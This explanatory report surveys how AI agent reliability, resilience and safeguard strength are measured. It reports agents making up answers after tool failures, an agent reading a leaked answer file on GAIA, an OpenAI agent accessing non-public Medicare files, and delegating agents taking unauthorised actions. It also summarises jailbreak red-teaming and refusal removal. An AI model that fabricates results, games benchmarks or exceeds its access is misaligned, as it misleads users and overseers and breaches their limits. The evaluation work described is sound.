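| Consistency | Same result in every run | $(2\hat p-1)^2$, averaged over tasks | 0.423 (older formula) |
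| Consistency | Same mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference in action frequencies between runs | 0.825 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 1 minus the average share of actions one must edit to turn one run into another | 0.705 |
| Consistency | Similar cost and time | $e^{-CV}$ | 0.797 |
| Robustness | Tool failures | $\min(A_{\text{fault}}/A_0,\,1)$ | 0.806 |
| Robustness | Changed data formats and tool interfaces | $\min(A_{\text{changed}}/A_0,\,1)$ | 1.000 |
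| Robustness | Reworded instructions | $\min(A_{\text{reworded}}/A_0,\,1)$ | 0.737 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate | 0.529 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.421 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of $(c-y)^2$ | 0.532 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.669 |
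| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks with a violation | 0.419 |

Here $\hat p$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task, and $CV$ is the standard deviation of resource use divided by its mean, averaged over types of resource. $A_0$ is accuracy under normal conditions. In the Brier score, $c$ is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

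Suppose an agent checks the stock, charges the card and ships the parcel on one run, but charges the card before checking the stock on the next. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the agent scores 1 on that metric. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in three actions, so the agent scores 0.33 for order. If something interrupts the second run after the first step, the customer has paid for an item that may be out of stock.

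The first formula in the table corrects the one in the preprint, which divided the sample variance of a task's results by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, to remove the effect of accuracy, and subtracted the ratio from 1. When results are either pass or fail, the sample variance over five runs is 5/4 of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ unless all five agree. Every task with mixed results therefore scored −1/4, which the software raised to zero. As a result, the metric equaled the share of tasks with the same result in every run, which was 11 of 26 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

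Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, credits four readers with independently noticing a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency. The corrected formula gives 0.36 to a task that the agent solves in four out of five runs and 0.04 to one that it solves in three out of five. The team's announcement, *New Paper*, reported outcome consistency scores between 0.30 and 0.75, while the tracker now lists 0.55 to 0.87 for a partly different set of models.

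The new formula still gives slightly high scores with only five runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but it would average 0.2 because all five runs sometimes have the same result by chance. A high score doesn't mean that the agent succeeds. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of 15, probably because it fails so regularly.

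### Did reliability rise with capability?

The preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the final version covers 15, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 of GAIA's questions, which require searching the web, reading files and combining information. From τ-bench they kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Such errors can distort accuracy scores and can also make an agent look overconfident when it confidently gives a correct answer that the answer key marks as wrong.

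Each agent attempted every task five times. For the robustness tests, the team added tool failures, changed data formats or had GPT-4o reword the instructions, often with the typos and abbreviations real users produce. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. Users who leave it on may therefore see less consistency than the team measured.

The researchers conclude that reliability improved only slightly over about two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on every run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. On τ-bench, most agents'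 stated confidence predicted which tasks they had solved no better than chance.

Most models handled tool failures well, but some handled reworded instructions much better than others. The test software disrupts 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it retries them itself, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. The result on tool failures is therefore weaker than the 20% rate suggests.

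The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on the scales used to measure them. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The two are strongly correlated (about 0.92), but an increase of ten percentage points in accuracy is associated with an increase of only about 0.026 in reliability. This is partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, is already between 0.84 and 0.99 and can't rise much further.

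The overall score also doesn't fully separate reliability from capability, although the researchers designed the metrics to do so. Predictability varies far more between agents than consistency or robustness, and the Brier score used to measure it rewards accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91. Yet both are perfectly calibrated, and neither reports more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. The individual metrics are better evidence that reliability and capability are distinct. Consistency has a correlation of only about 0.54 with accuracy, which supports the narrower claim that more capable agents aren't automatically more consistent.

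The researchers argue for measuring reliability separately from capability because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They expect some people to object that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but note that new benchmarks tend to be harder than the ones they replace.

Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

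### Averages and severe failures

The overall reliability score is a plain average of three dimensions:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{predictability}} + R_{\text{robustness}}\big)$$

Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 0.662 on consistency. This score uses the average of the two metrics for actions, 0.765, so that actions don't count double. Predictability is the Brier score, 0.532, and robustness is 0.848. The overall score is the average of these three scores, 0.68. The researchers chose equal weights but advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application. For example, consistency may even be undesirable in a brainstorming tool.

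They deliberately left safety out of the average because neither the rarity of catastrophes nor high consistency should make up for them. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% shouldn't get a good score. They recommend treating safety as a condition an agent has to meet before anyone considers its other scores.

The separate safety score still contains an average, however. It subtracts the risk, which is the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity:

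$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - (1-S_{\text{compliance}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose one agent commits 40 mild violations in 1,000 tasks, such as putting files in the wrong folder, while another permanently deletes important data in 10 of 1,000 tasks. The first agent's risk is 0.04 × 0.25 and the second's is 0.01 × 1. Both equal 0.01, so both agents get a safety score of 0.99. A company choosing between them would need to see the number of severe violations, which the team also reports for τ-bench.

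GPT-4o judged violations and their severity, which the researchers list as a limitation. The conversion from its ratings to severities is also lenient. The judge's instructions describe exposing personal data as a "high" severity error, rated 6 to 8 out of 10, but a rating in that range counts as a severity of only 0.5.

Severe violations were rare among recent models on τ-bench, and the most common violations concerned money, such as incorrect charges or refunds. But five runs of each of 26 tasks give only 130 runs. By the rule of three, an agent with no severe violations in 130 independent runs could still commit one in up to about 2.3% of runs. If repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, the evidence is closer to 26 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 11%.

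### The agent is more than a model

All of these scores measure a model together with its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them, which developers call a scaffold or harness. The Princeton team used one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledges that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results.

They also found faults in their own test setup. On GAIA, the agent had access to a folder with a file containing the correct answer, and some file paths revealed the name of the benchmark. In many cases the agent went straight to a website where someone had posted the answers. Other faults made the agent look worse. For example, a missing software component caused it to fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. The team fixed these problems for the final version. A user who saw only the original scores couldn't have told which successes and failures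 came from the model.

The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. Suppose a model scores 60% with a benchmark's standard harness and 95% with one that its developer built to suit it. The 60% score is better for comparing models from different companies. The 95% score may be closer to what a customer would get, but only if the customer uses similar software.

People can be part of the system too. Pan and colleagues describe an assistant for maintenance workers that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and makes the wrong repair, even though no single component appears to have failed. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents delegated work through several levels. In some of these hierarchies, more levels led to more unauthorised actions even when the agents completed more tasks.

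In traditional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The Princeton researchers argue that this definition doesn't yet work for agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or what mix of tasks an agent will face. They present their metrics as a practical starting point. Pan and colleagues stay closer to the traditional definition. They want developers to state, for each system, what counts as a failure, under which conditions a reliability claim holds and what evidence supports it.

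Their definition of failure is stricter than τ-bench's. A correct answer from unsound reasoning counts as a failure, and an agent succeeds if it recognises that it lacks the information to answer and asks a person. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in τ-bench, an agent that issues a refund without asking the customer to confirm can still pass if the database ends up correct.

Pan and colleagues also want companies to record how much people use their agents. Ten reported incidents amount to a much higher incident rate if the agent has completed a thousand tasks than if it has completed ten million, but incident reports rarely include the number of tasks.

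The evidence for a reliability claim applies only to the exact configuration tested. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers who change the model, a prompt, a tool or a workflow retest whatever the change could affect. Retesting is harder for systems that learn from their own experience and change themselves while in use. For these systems, Pan and colleagues propose treating every lasting change the system makes to itself as a new version that has to qualify again.

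## How can recovery from failure be measured?

A success rate measures how often an agent fails but not what happens afterward. Civil engineers have measured recovery from failure for longer than AI researchers have. A strong earthquake will damage some hospitals and water mains whatever anyone does, and it matters whether water service returns in a day or a month.

### The resilience curve

Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, plotted the performance of a service over time. The line runs at 100% until the earthquake, drops, and climbs back as repairs proceed. The area between the line and 100% measures the loss:

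$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \big(1 - Q(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here $Q(t)$ is performance as a share of its normal level, $t_0$ is when the disruption occurs and $t_1$ is when performance has fully recovered. If performance drops instantly and then recovers at a constant rate, the loss is the area of a triangle, so halving either the depth of the drop or the recovery time halves the loss.

Because the area combines depth and duration, it can hide a large difference between two systems:

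| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance during the disruption | 20% | 80% |
| Duration | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Lost area, in hours of full performance | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |

A looks better when recovery is measured by area, and B looks better when it is measured by depth of fall. A is probably the better choice for a service that translates a backlog of documents, because it loses less work overall and the documents can wait an hour. B is better for a service that routes emergency calls, because under A four in five callers would get no answer during the hour when performance drops.

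A single resilience curve shows how far performance falls in one disruption and how quickly it recovers, but the word "resilience" covers more than that. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (Woods, 2015) distinguishes four senses. Rebound is the return to normal after a disruption, and robustness is the ability to absorb a disturbance. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch instead of suddenly collapsing when demands exceed what the designers planned for. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over the long term as the system and its surroundings change. Measuring graceful extensibility takes a series of disruptions of increasing size, and measuring sustained adaptability could take years.

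### A simulated power grid

Tjhay and colleagues measured the lost area for their AI assistant for grid operators. They ran the assistant on a simulated grid for up to four weeks of simulated time, with and without corrupted inputs, and calculated the area between the two reward curves. The disruptions were random measurement errors, small changes recomputed at every step to make the assistant's best action look worse, and attacks by a program that had learned when to attack.

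The lost area per 1,000 steps was about 10 for the small changes, 109 for the learned attacks and between 47 and 146 for the random errors. The lost area did not rise steadily with the frequency of the random errors. It was 146 when a new error appeared with a probability of 40% at each step, but 78 when one appeared at every step.

The learned attacks made the grid fail in less than 30% of the time it normally survived. Their lost area was still smaller than that of the random errors at 40%, even though the grid survived much longer under those errors. This is probably because a reward curve stops when the grid fails, so the area leaves out everything lost after the blackout.

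Tjhay and colleagues defined the recovery period as the time from the lowest reward to the highest reward after it. A run can recover by this definition without returning to normal, so they also reported how high the reward climbed. In their tests the corrupted inputs continued throughout, whereas Li and colleagues' resilience formula covers only the time after the disturbance has ended.

### Agents that share an orchard

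Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, extended the curve to groups of agents. In their simulated orchard, agents pick apples, and new apples grow at a rate that depends on how many are left on the tree. If the agents strip a tree bare, it disappears. In some groups, the agents were trained by reinforcement learning. In others, they were controlled by GPT-4, which received written descriptions of the orchard.

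One disruption made each apple vanish with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, and struck once, twice or three times in a run. The other brought in two bots that harvested unsustainably for a while. The researchers tracked apples per agent, trees per agent, equality and hunger, and compared each with runs that had no disruption. For one disruption and one of these measures, the score is

$$J = \frac{t_i + F\,\Delta t_f + G\,\Delta t_r}{t_i + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

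Here $t_i$ is the time before the disruption, $\Delta t_f$ is the time from the disruption to the lowest point, and $\Delta t_r$ is the time from that point until the group should have stabilised. $F$ and $G$ are the group's performance in those two periods as a share of its undisrupted performance. Full recovery isn't necessary, but the score rises as the group gets closer to it.

The formula counts the quiet time before the disruption as perfect performance, which can change which system scores higher. For systems A and B above, with no quiet time, $J$ is the performance during the disruption, 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. With ten quiet hours beforehand, A scores 10.2/11, or 0.93, and B scores 18/20, or 0.90. A scores higher than B when the quiet time exceeds five hours, although each system's performance during the disruption is unchanged.

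When a second disruption follows, the method rewards improvement by combining the two scores as

$$\frac{J_1+J_2}{2}\,\big(1 + J_2 - J_1\big)$$

The method rewards improvement, based on the idea that a resilient group learns from trouble. But this means that doing badly at first can raise the total. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, while a group that scores 0.8 both times gets 0.80. The method combines its four measures with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest value. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while a plain average would give 0.7.

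The trained agents generally scored higher when apples vanished, and the GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three tests with the greedy bots. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that this is because the trained agents had been exposed to varying numbers of apples in training, while the GPT-4 agents changed their behaviour in response to the bots. These results don't show that either group is more resilient in general.

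The trained agents also scored higher after three mild losses of apples than after two. The researchers attribute this to the group's growing tolerance, but the formula's bonus for improvement could also explain it. The difference could also be due to chance, since each curve is an average of only five runs.

### Household robots

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) turns three of Woods's senses into metrics for embodied agents, which control a body such as a robot's, in this case inside a household simulator. It leaves out sustained adaptability because that is harder to observe while an agent carries out a task. For rebound, the metric is recovery cost:

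$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*}\; g_t$$

The sum runs from step $t_d$, when the agent departs from its normal course, to step $t_r$, when it returns to acceptable execution. The fraction compares the time a step takes with the normal time. The factor $g_t$ combines extra planning, extra movement, and extra risk or lost progress, relative to undisturbed runs at the same stage. Dividing by the remaining work $W$ adjusts for how early or late in the task the disruption comes.

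The metric for stability is the largest change in how erratic the agent's progress is, per unit of perturbation:

$$\beta = \sup_{z,\rho} \frac{|\ell(\rho(z)) - \ell(z)|}{\|\rho\|}$$

Here $z$ is a run, $\rho$ is a perturbation of size $\|\rho\|$, and $\ell$ is higher when progress is more erratic. This measures something closer to robustness than to recovery.

For graceful extensibility, the researchers increase the stress $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and check five requirements, on progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety. For each one they compute a ratio that equals 1 when the agents just meet the requirement and is higher when they do better. They average the $K$ lowest ratios and subtract 1:

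$$M(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_{(j)}(\lambda) - 1$$

The stress capacity $\lambda^*$ is the highest stress at which $M$ is zero or more. Because $K$ is at least 2, an agent can pass while missing a requirement. For example, with $K=2$, ratios of 0.9 and 1.2 give a margin of +0.05, even if 0.9 is the safety ratio.

The researchers tested ten ways of controlling an agent on 400 household tasks, with changes to the physical surroundings, the objects and the wording of instructions. Physical perturbations raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. The table shows five of the ten methods. Lower values are better for recovery cost and $\beta$, and higher values are better for the other two measures.

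| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost | $\beta$ | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is nearly five times as high. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost of all ten methods but also one of the lowest success rates. This may be because recovery cost covers only the period until the agent recovers, so disruptions from which it never recovers could be missing from the average.

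Improving one of these properties often made another worse. A change meant to help agents under high stress raised completion from 83.3% to 91.7%, but it also raised recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. Another change cut recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but completion fell from 88.7% to 81.9%. A single resilience score would have to weight these properties against each other, and the right weights are different for a robot that carries laundry than for one that carries medicine.

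### Recovering from one's own mistakes

Agents also make mistakes without anyone disturbing them. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, proposed a metric called multi-step task resilience. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, give the formula:

$$\text{MTR} = \frac{\text{tasks with successful self-recovery}}{\text{all multi-step tasks}} \times 100$$

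AlShikh and colleagues count a recovery when an agent overcomes an initial error or ambiguity without help. Their best agent scored 28.8%, but a low score does not necessarily mean poor recovery, because the formula divides by all multi-step tasks, including those in which nothing went wrong. An agent that makes mistakes in 10% of its tasks and corrects all of them scores 10%, while one that makes mistakes in 60% and corrects half of them scores 30%, even though it leaves mistakes uncorrected in 30% of its tasks.

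Dividing by the number of tasks in which the agent made a mistake would give 100% and 50%, which ranks the two agents correctly. Even then, one agent's mistakes may be harder to correct than the other's, so a fair comparison requires both agents to face the same problems.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and broke a chosen tool call in one of nine ways. Some faults were temporary, and a retry worked half the time. Others were permanent, so the agent had to use another route, which every task had. The study counted a correct final answer by any route as recovery.

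Across 2,100 runs, the four agents recovered in 19% to 68% of cases. These rates are slightly flattering, because they include 118 runs in which the agent never made the call that the researchers had planned to break. Kaynar and colleagues also separated agents that admitted failure from agents that gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. These are the results for four of the nine faults:

| Fault | Correct answer | Made-up answer | Honest failure |
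|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run with incomplete data, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An agent that reports its failure hasn't recovered, but a person can then take over, as the driver did when Car B handed over control in the fog. Permission errors led to the fewest correct answers, but incomplete data may be the worse fault in practice, because nobody knows there is anything to repair.

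Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the kind of fault than on the model. The kind of fault did account for more of the variation in made-up answers, but only 6.1% compared with 3.8% for the model, so neither predicts much about an individual run.

Adding a monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered the share of made-up answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor consisted of a second, stronger model that watched for problems and a program that checked whether the figures in the answer appeared in any tool's output.

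*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it, using six models and 24 tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the trials with faults, they detected about 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the wrong values.

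Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it ended in the same state as the same model's run without a fault. Two runs without faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the baseline for recovery is that rate, not 100%. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery below the baseline, to 39.9%. An agent could also be counted as recovered without noticing the fault, because wrong values left the underlying records intact and an agent that never used the wrong value could still finish correctly.

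Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their plans 10.4 points more often and recovered about as often.

Other tests give very different impressions of recovery because they use different faults. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) used mostly permanent faults, and the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models tested kept no larger share of its score than the smaller one.

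Whether recovery is possible depends on the fault. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore labels each fault by whether a retry can succeed. A retry may help after a short network delay, but not after an account is suspended. Task length also matters. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults with a fixed probability per step, so longer tasks are likely to have more faults.

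### Robust from outside, resilient from inside

An agent that retries a failed call and finishes the task has recovered from the failure of one step. A user who sees only the finished task would call the agent robust, and the Princeton team classifies tool failures under robustness. MLCommons' "Resilience Gap" measures robustness in this sense by comparing final scores with and without a disruption. To measure recovery, testers have to record what happens between the disruption and the final result.

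*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a final score can't show whether an agent discarded good work on the way or resumed from a version that had already failed a check. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents in 120 healthcare scenarios with accumulating problems and warns against treating persistence as recovery. It checks whether agents revise blocked work, keep the progress they can and make the changes clear to the people concerned. Kaynar and colleagues' results support the warning. When agents repeated a visibly failing call three or more times under a permanent fault, they reached the correct answer in only 10.9% of runs.

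### Timing an organisation's response

Once a failure gets past the agent and its software, people have to notice it, stop it from doing more harm and repair the damage. Incident responders measure these stages as time to detect, time to contain and time to repair.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Detection therefore took 44 to 74 days, and the report came 84 days after the access. The time to contain or repair can't be calculated from these dates. The agent may have stopped within minutes, but OpenAI couldn't check that until it knew about the access.

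OpenAI might have discovered the same behaviour in the same model within a day, instead of after 84 days, if it had kept different logs or assigned someone to read them. The 10 to 40 days between discovery and report depended on people and procedures. A robustness test of the model would not have predicted either delay.

A resilience curve might not show this kind of incident. If performance means the share of tasks completed, the curve can stay at 100% while an agent reads files it isn't allowed to see. Some of the loss is also permanent, because OpenAI can block further access to the files but can't undo the access that already happened.

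Average detection times can also mislead because they include only detected incidents. Suppose a company took one day to detect each of its three known incidents. It then improves its monitoring and discovers a fourth that began 60 days earlier. The average rises from one day to almost 16, even though the company has become better at detection.

Resilience is also hard to compare over time because it includes adapting after a failure, which changes the system. Robustness testers can keep a system fixed and repeat the test. But if OpenAI fixes the weakness that let its agent in, repeating the incident doesn't test recovery, because the agent no longer gets in. A new incident does test recovery, but it may be easier or harder than the old one. This problem is normal for systems that are updated continuously, as NIST recommends.

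Organisations can measure their response to failures by staging incidents. Kraishan notes that engineers already introduce controlled failures into live services to find weaknesses before customers do. A company could have an agent open a marked but harmless file outside its permitted area, then time how long the staff take to notice, block the agent and close the gap that let it in. The result would apply only to that kind of incident and the staff on duty, and it would overstate their usual speed if they were expecting a drill.

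## What do evaluators use in place of a single score?

A bank that wants to offer its customers a chatbot has to decide whether the chatbot is robust enough, and it can't wait for a perfect score. It could rely on a letter grade or, for an agent, a profile of reliability metrics. Evaluators can also assess a system without scoring all of it, by measuring how much work it takes to break, checking the evidence for one precise claim, watching people use it, or examining how its developer works.

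### Hours and money

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, tests the safeguards of leading AI systems by measuring how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. This is a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests and gets answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The experts who search for one are known as a red team.

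The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The red team needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one of them and over seven hours for the other, about 40 times as long. Evaluators can tell the two systems apart by the time taken, but not by whether the safeguards can fail at all, because the team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

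The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the same red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour result involved requests about biology, and the attackers had gained experience since then, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker.

Part of the 40-fold difference arises because the 10-minute attack used a publicly known vulnerability, while the seven-hour attack required a new one. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the attacks cost about $33 and $1,400. But if the expert posts the new jailbreak online, the next attacker may need only a few minutes. The seven-hour figure therefore applies only to the first attacker, and only until the developer fixes the weakness.

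The result also depends on the attacker's skill and access. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. But anyone can download an open-weight model, cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring program. The developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

The choice of requests matters just as much. AISI found safeguards much easier to break outside biological misuse, and some models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. The same model can therefore take seven hours of effort to break for one request and none for another. Effort also varies between providers, ranging from about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models in *State of Jailbreaks*.

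Effort is also hard to measure repeatedly, because a red team that has found a jailbreak can't search the same system again as if it knew nothing. A second team could start fresh, but it might need two hours or twenty, and a single result doesn't show how wide that spread is. Attack methods also change. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, the attacker uses less human time and more computing power, so a drop in hours may reflect better tools rather than weaker safeguards.

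Bug bounties measure the effort of an attack in money. A company offers a reward to outsiders who get past its safeguards. If someone claims a $20,000 reward for a universal jailbreak within a week, $20,000 was enough to get someone to break the system. If nobody claims the reward, the company learns less. Skilled attackers may have tried and failed, but they may also have found better-paid work, or found a jailbreak and kept it to themselves. The company can ask participants how seriously and how long they tried, though it has to trust their answers.

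Effort is a good measure of delay, because if a dangerous ability is hard to get out of the leading models, governments and companies have some time to prepare before cheaper, less protected models have it too. But even an accurate effort figure doesn't measure harm. AISI points out that a model's compliance with a request doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

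### Arguing from evidence

Effort measures apply only where there is an attacker. A car maker that wants to know whether a camera can handle noise could, for example, state a robustness claim instead and have an auditor decide whether the evidence supports it.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish an audit from a test. A test produces observations, such as an accuracy of 92% on noisy pictures. An audit judges whether those observations are good enough for the claim and states the limits of that judgement. Their example of a claim is that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when the pictures contain random noise of a stated strength. Here is how an audit of such a claim could go, with invented figures:

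1. **The claim.** A car maker states that version 3.2 of its road-sign classifier labels at least 90% of daytime pictures from its front camera correctly when each pixel value has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. **The criterion.** The car maker and the auditor agree before the test that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to be at least 90%.
3. **The test.** The car maker adds the noise to 2,000 pictures, and the classifier labels 1,840 of them correctly. That is 92%, with an interval from 90.8% to 93.2%, so the classifier appears to pass.
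4. **The evidence check.** The auditor compares the test pictures with the training data and finds 400 of them in both. The classifier got 392 of these right, probably because it had seen them before.
5. **The recalculation.** Without them, the classifier is right on 1,448 of 1,600 pictures. That is 90.5%, with an interval from 89.1% to 91.9%.
6. **The verdict.** The evidence doesn't support the claim.

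The claim may still be true despite the verdict, since the best estimate is 90.5%. But if that is the true accuracy, the car maker would need about 13,000 new pictures to expect an interval that stays above 90%. It could lower the claim to 89%, but would then have to explain why 90% seemed necessary before the test. The auditor should also record that the test doesn't cover fog or night driving, and that a new camera or classifier version would require another assessment.

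The auditor could find the overlap only by looking at the training data. Owotogbe and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, which can include code, documentation, data and the developer's internal results. An auditor with black-box access would probably have accepted the 92%, and white-box access might not have helped much either.

The car maker needs more than a claim about noise to decide whether to use the classifier. It can write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The main claim might be that the classifier is acceptable for warning drivers about speed limits on motorways. Several smaller claims support it, such as claims about noise, fog, and what happens when the camera fails, each with its own evidence. The car maker also has to state the argument's assumptions.

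Suppose one assumption is that the camera never produces noise stronger than 0.1. A reviewer objects that camera sensors get noisier when hot, and that the car maker measured the noise in winter. The claim about noise could then be true and still fail to support the main claim. Unlike a table of scores, an assurance case records the assumption next to the evidence, which makes this kind of gap easier to find.

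Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and derived from them 43 requirements for what a robustness audit should cover. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. At least three quarters of the respondents agreed with each of 41 requirements, and support for the other two was somewhat lower. The researchers later added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated, after two respondents raised the problem of models, data and software from outside suppliers.

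This survey shows that the list is reasonable, but not that it works. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. Agreement with the requirements is also weak evidence, since few people would object to requiring auditors to check their data for errors. The more important question is how much checking to pay for. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited responded, and they may care more about audits than those who didn't.

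Some of the requirements also conflict. Auditors should use standardised metrics, so that results are comparable across systems, but also definitions, tests and thresholds that fit the particular domain. Both requirements are sensible, but an auditor of a road-sign classifier can't fully satisfy both. The list leaves this choice to the auditor, so two audits that follow it could still produce results that aren't comparable.

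An audit can also fail because the developer chose an easy claim. If the car maker already knows that its classifier handles noise well and fog badly, it can ask for an audit of the noise claim and advertise the result. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) found that deciding what to test was hard even for organisations in a voluntary pilot in Singapore. They rarely used ready-made benchmark data, except to check the content safety of public-facing applications. They mostly used test data specific to their own application, and many added red teaming or simulations.

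### Watching people use the system

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme observes what happens when people use a system, whereas an auditor can check only the claims that somebody thought to make. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST explains that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance.

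*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications based on language models. The three tasks were to talk about a television series without giving away the plot, to plan meals around a person's diet, and to plan a trip. The tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious problems. An application that reveals a plot twist might also reveal personal data, and one that invents a landmark might also state other falsehoods with confidence.

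NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- In model testing, a script sends fixed prompts. The meal planner, for example, had to suggest a barbecue for a person with a nut allergy.
- In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules.
- In field testing, ordinary users carry out the task and stop when they have what they need.

An application breaks its rules if it gives out forbidden information or withholds information it should provide, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss the series at all doesn't pass. Annotators labelled the dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

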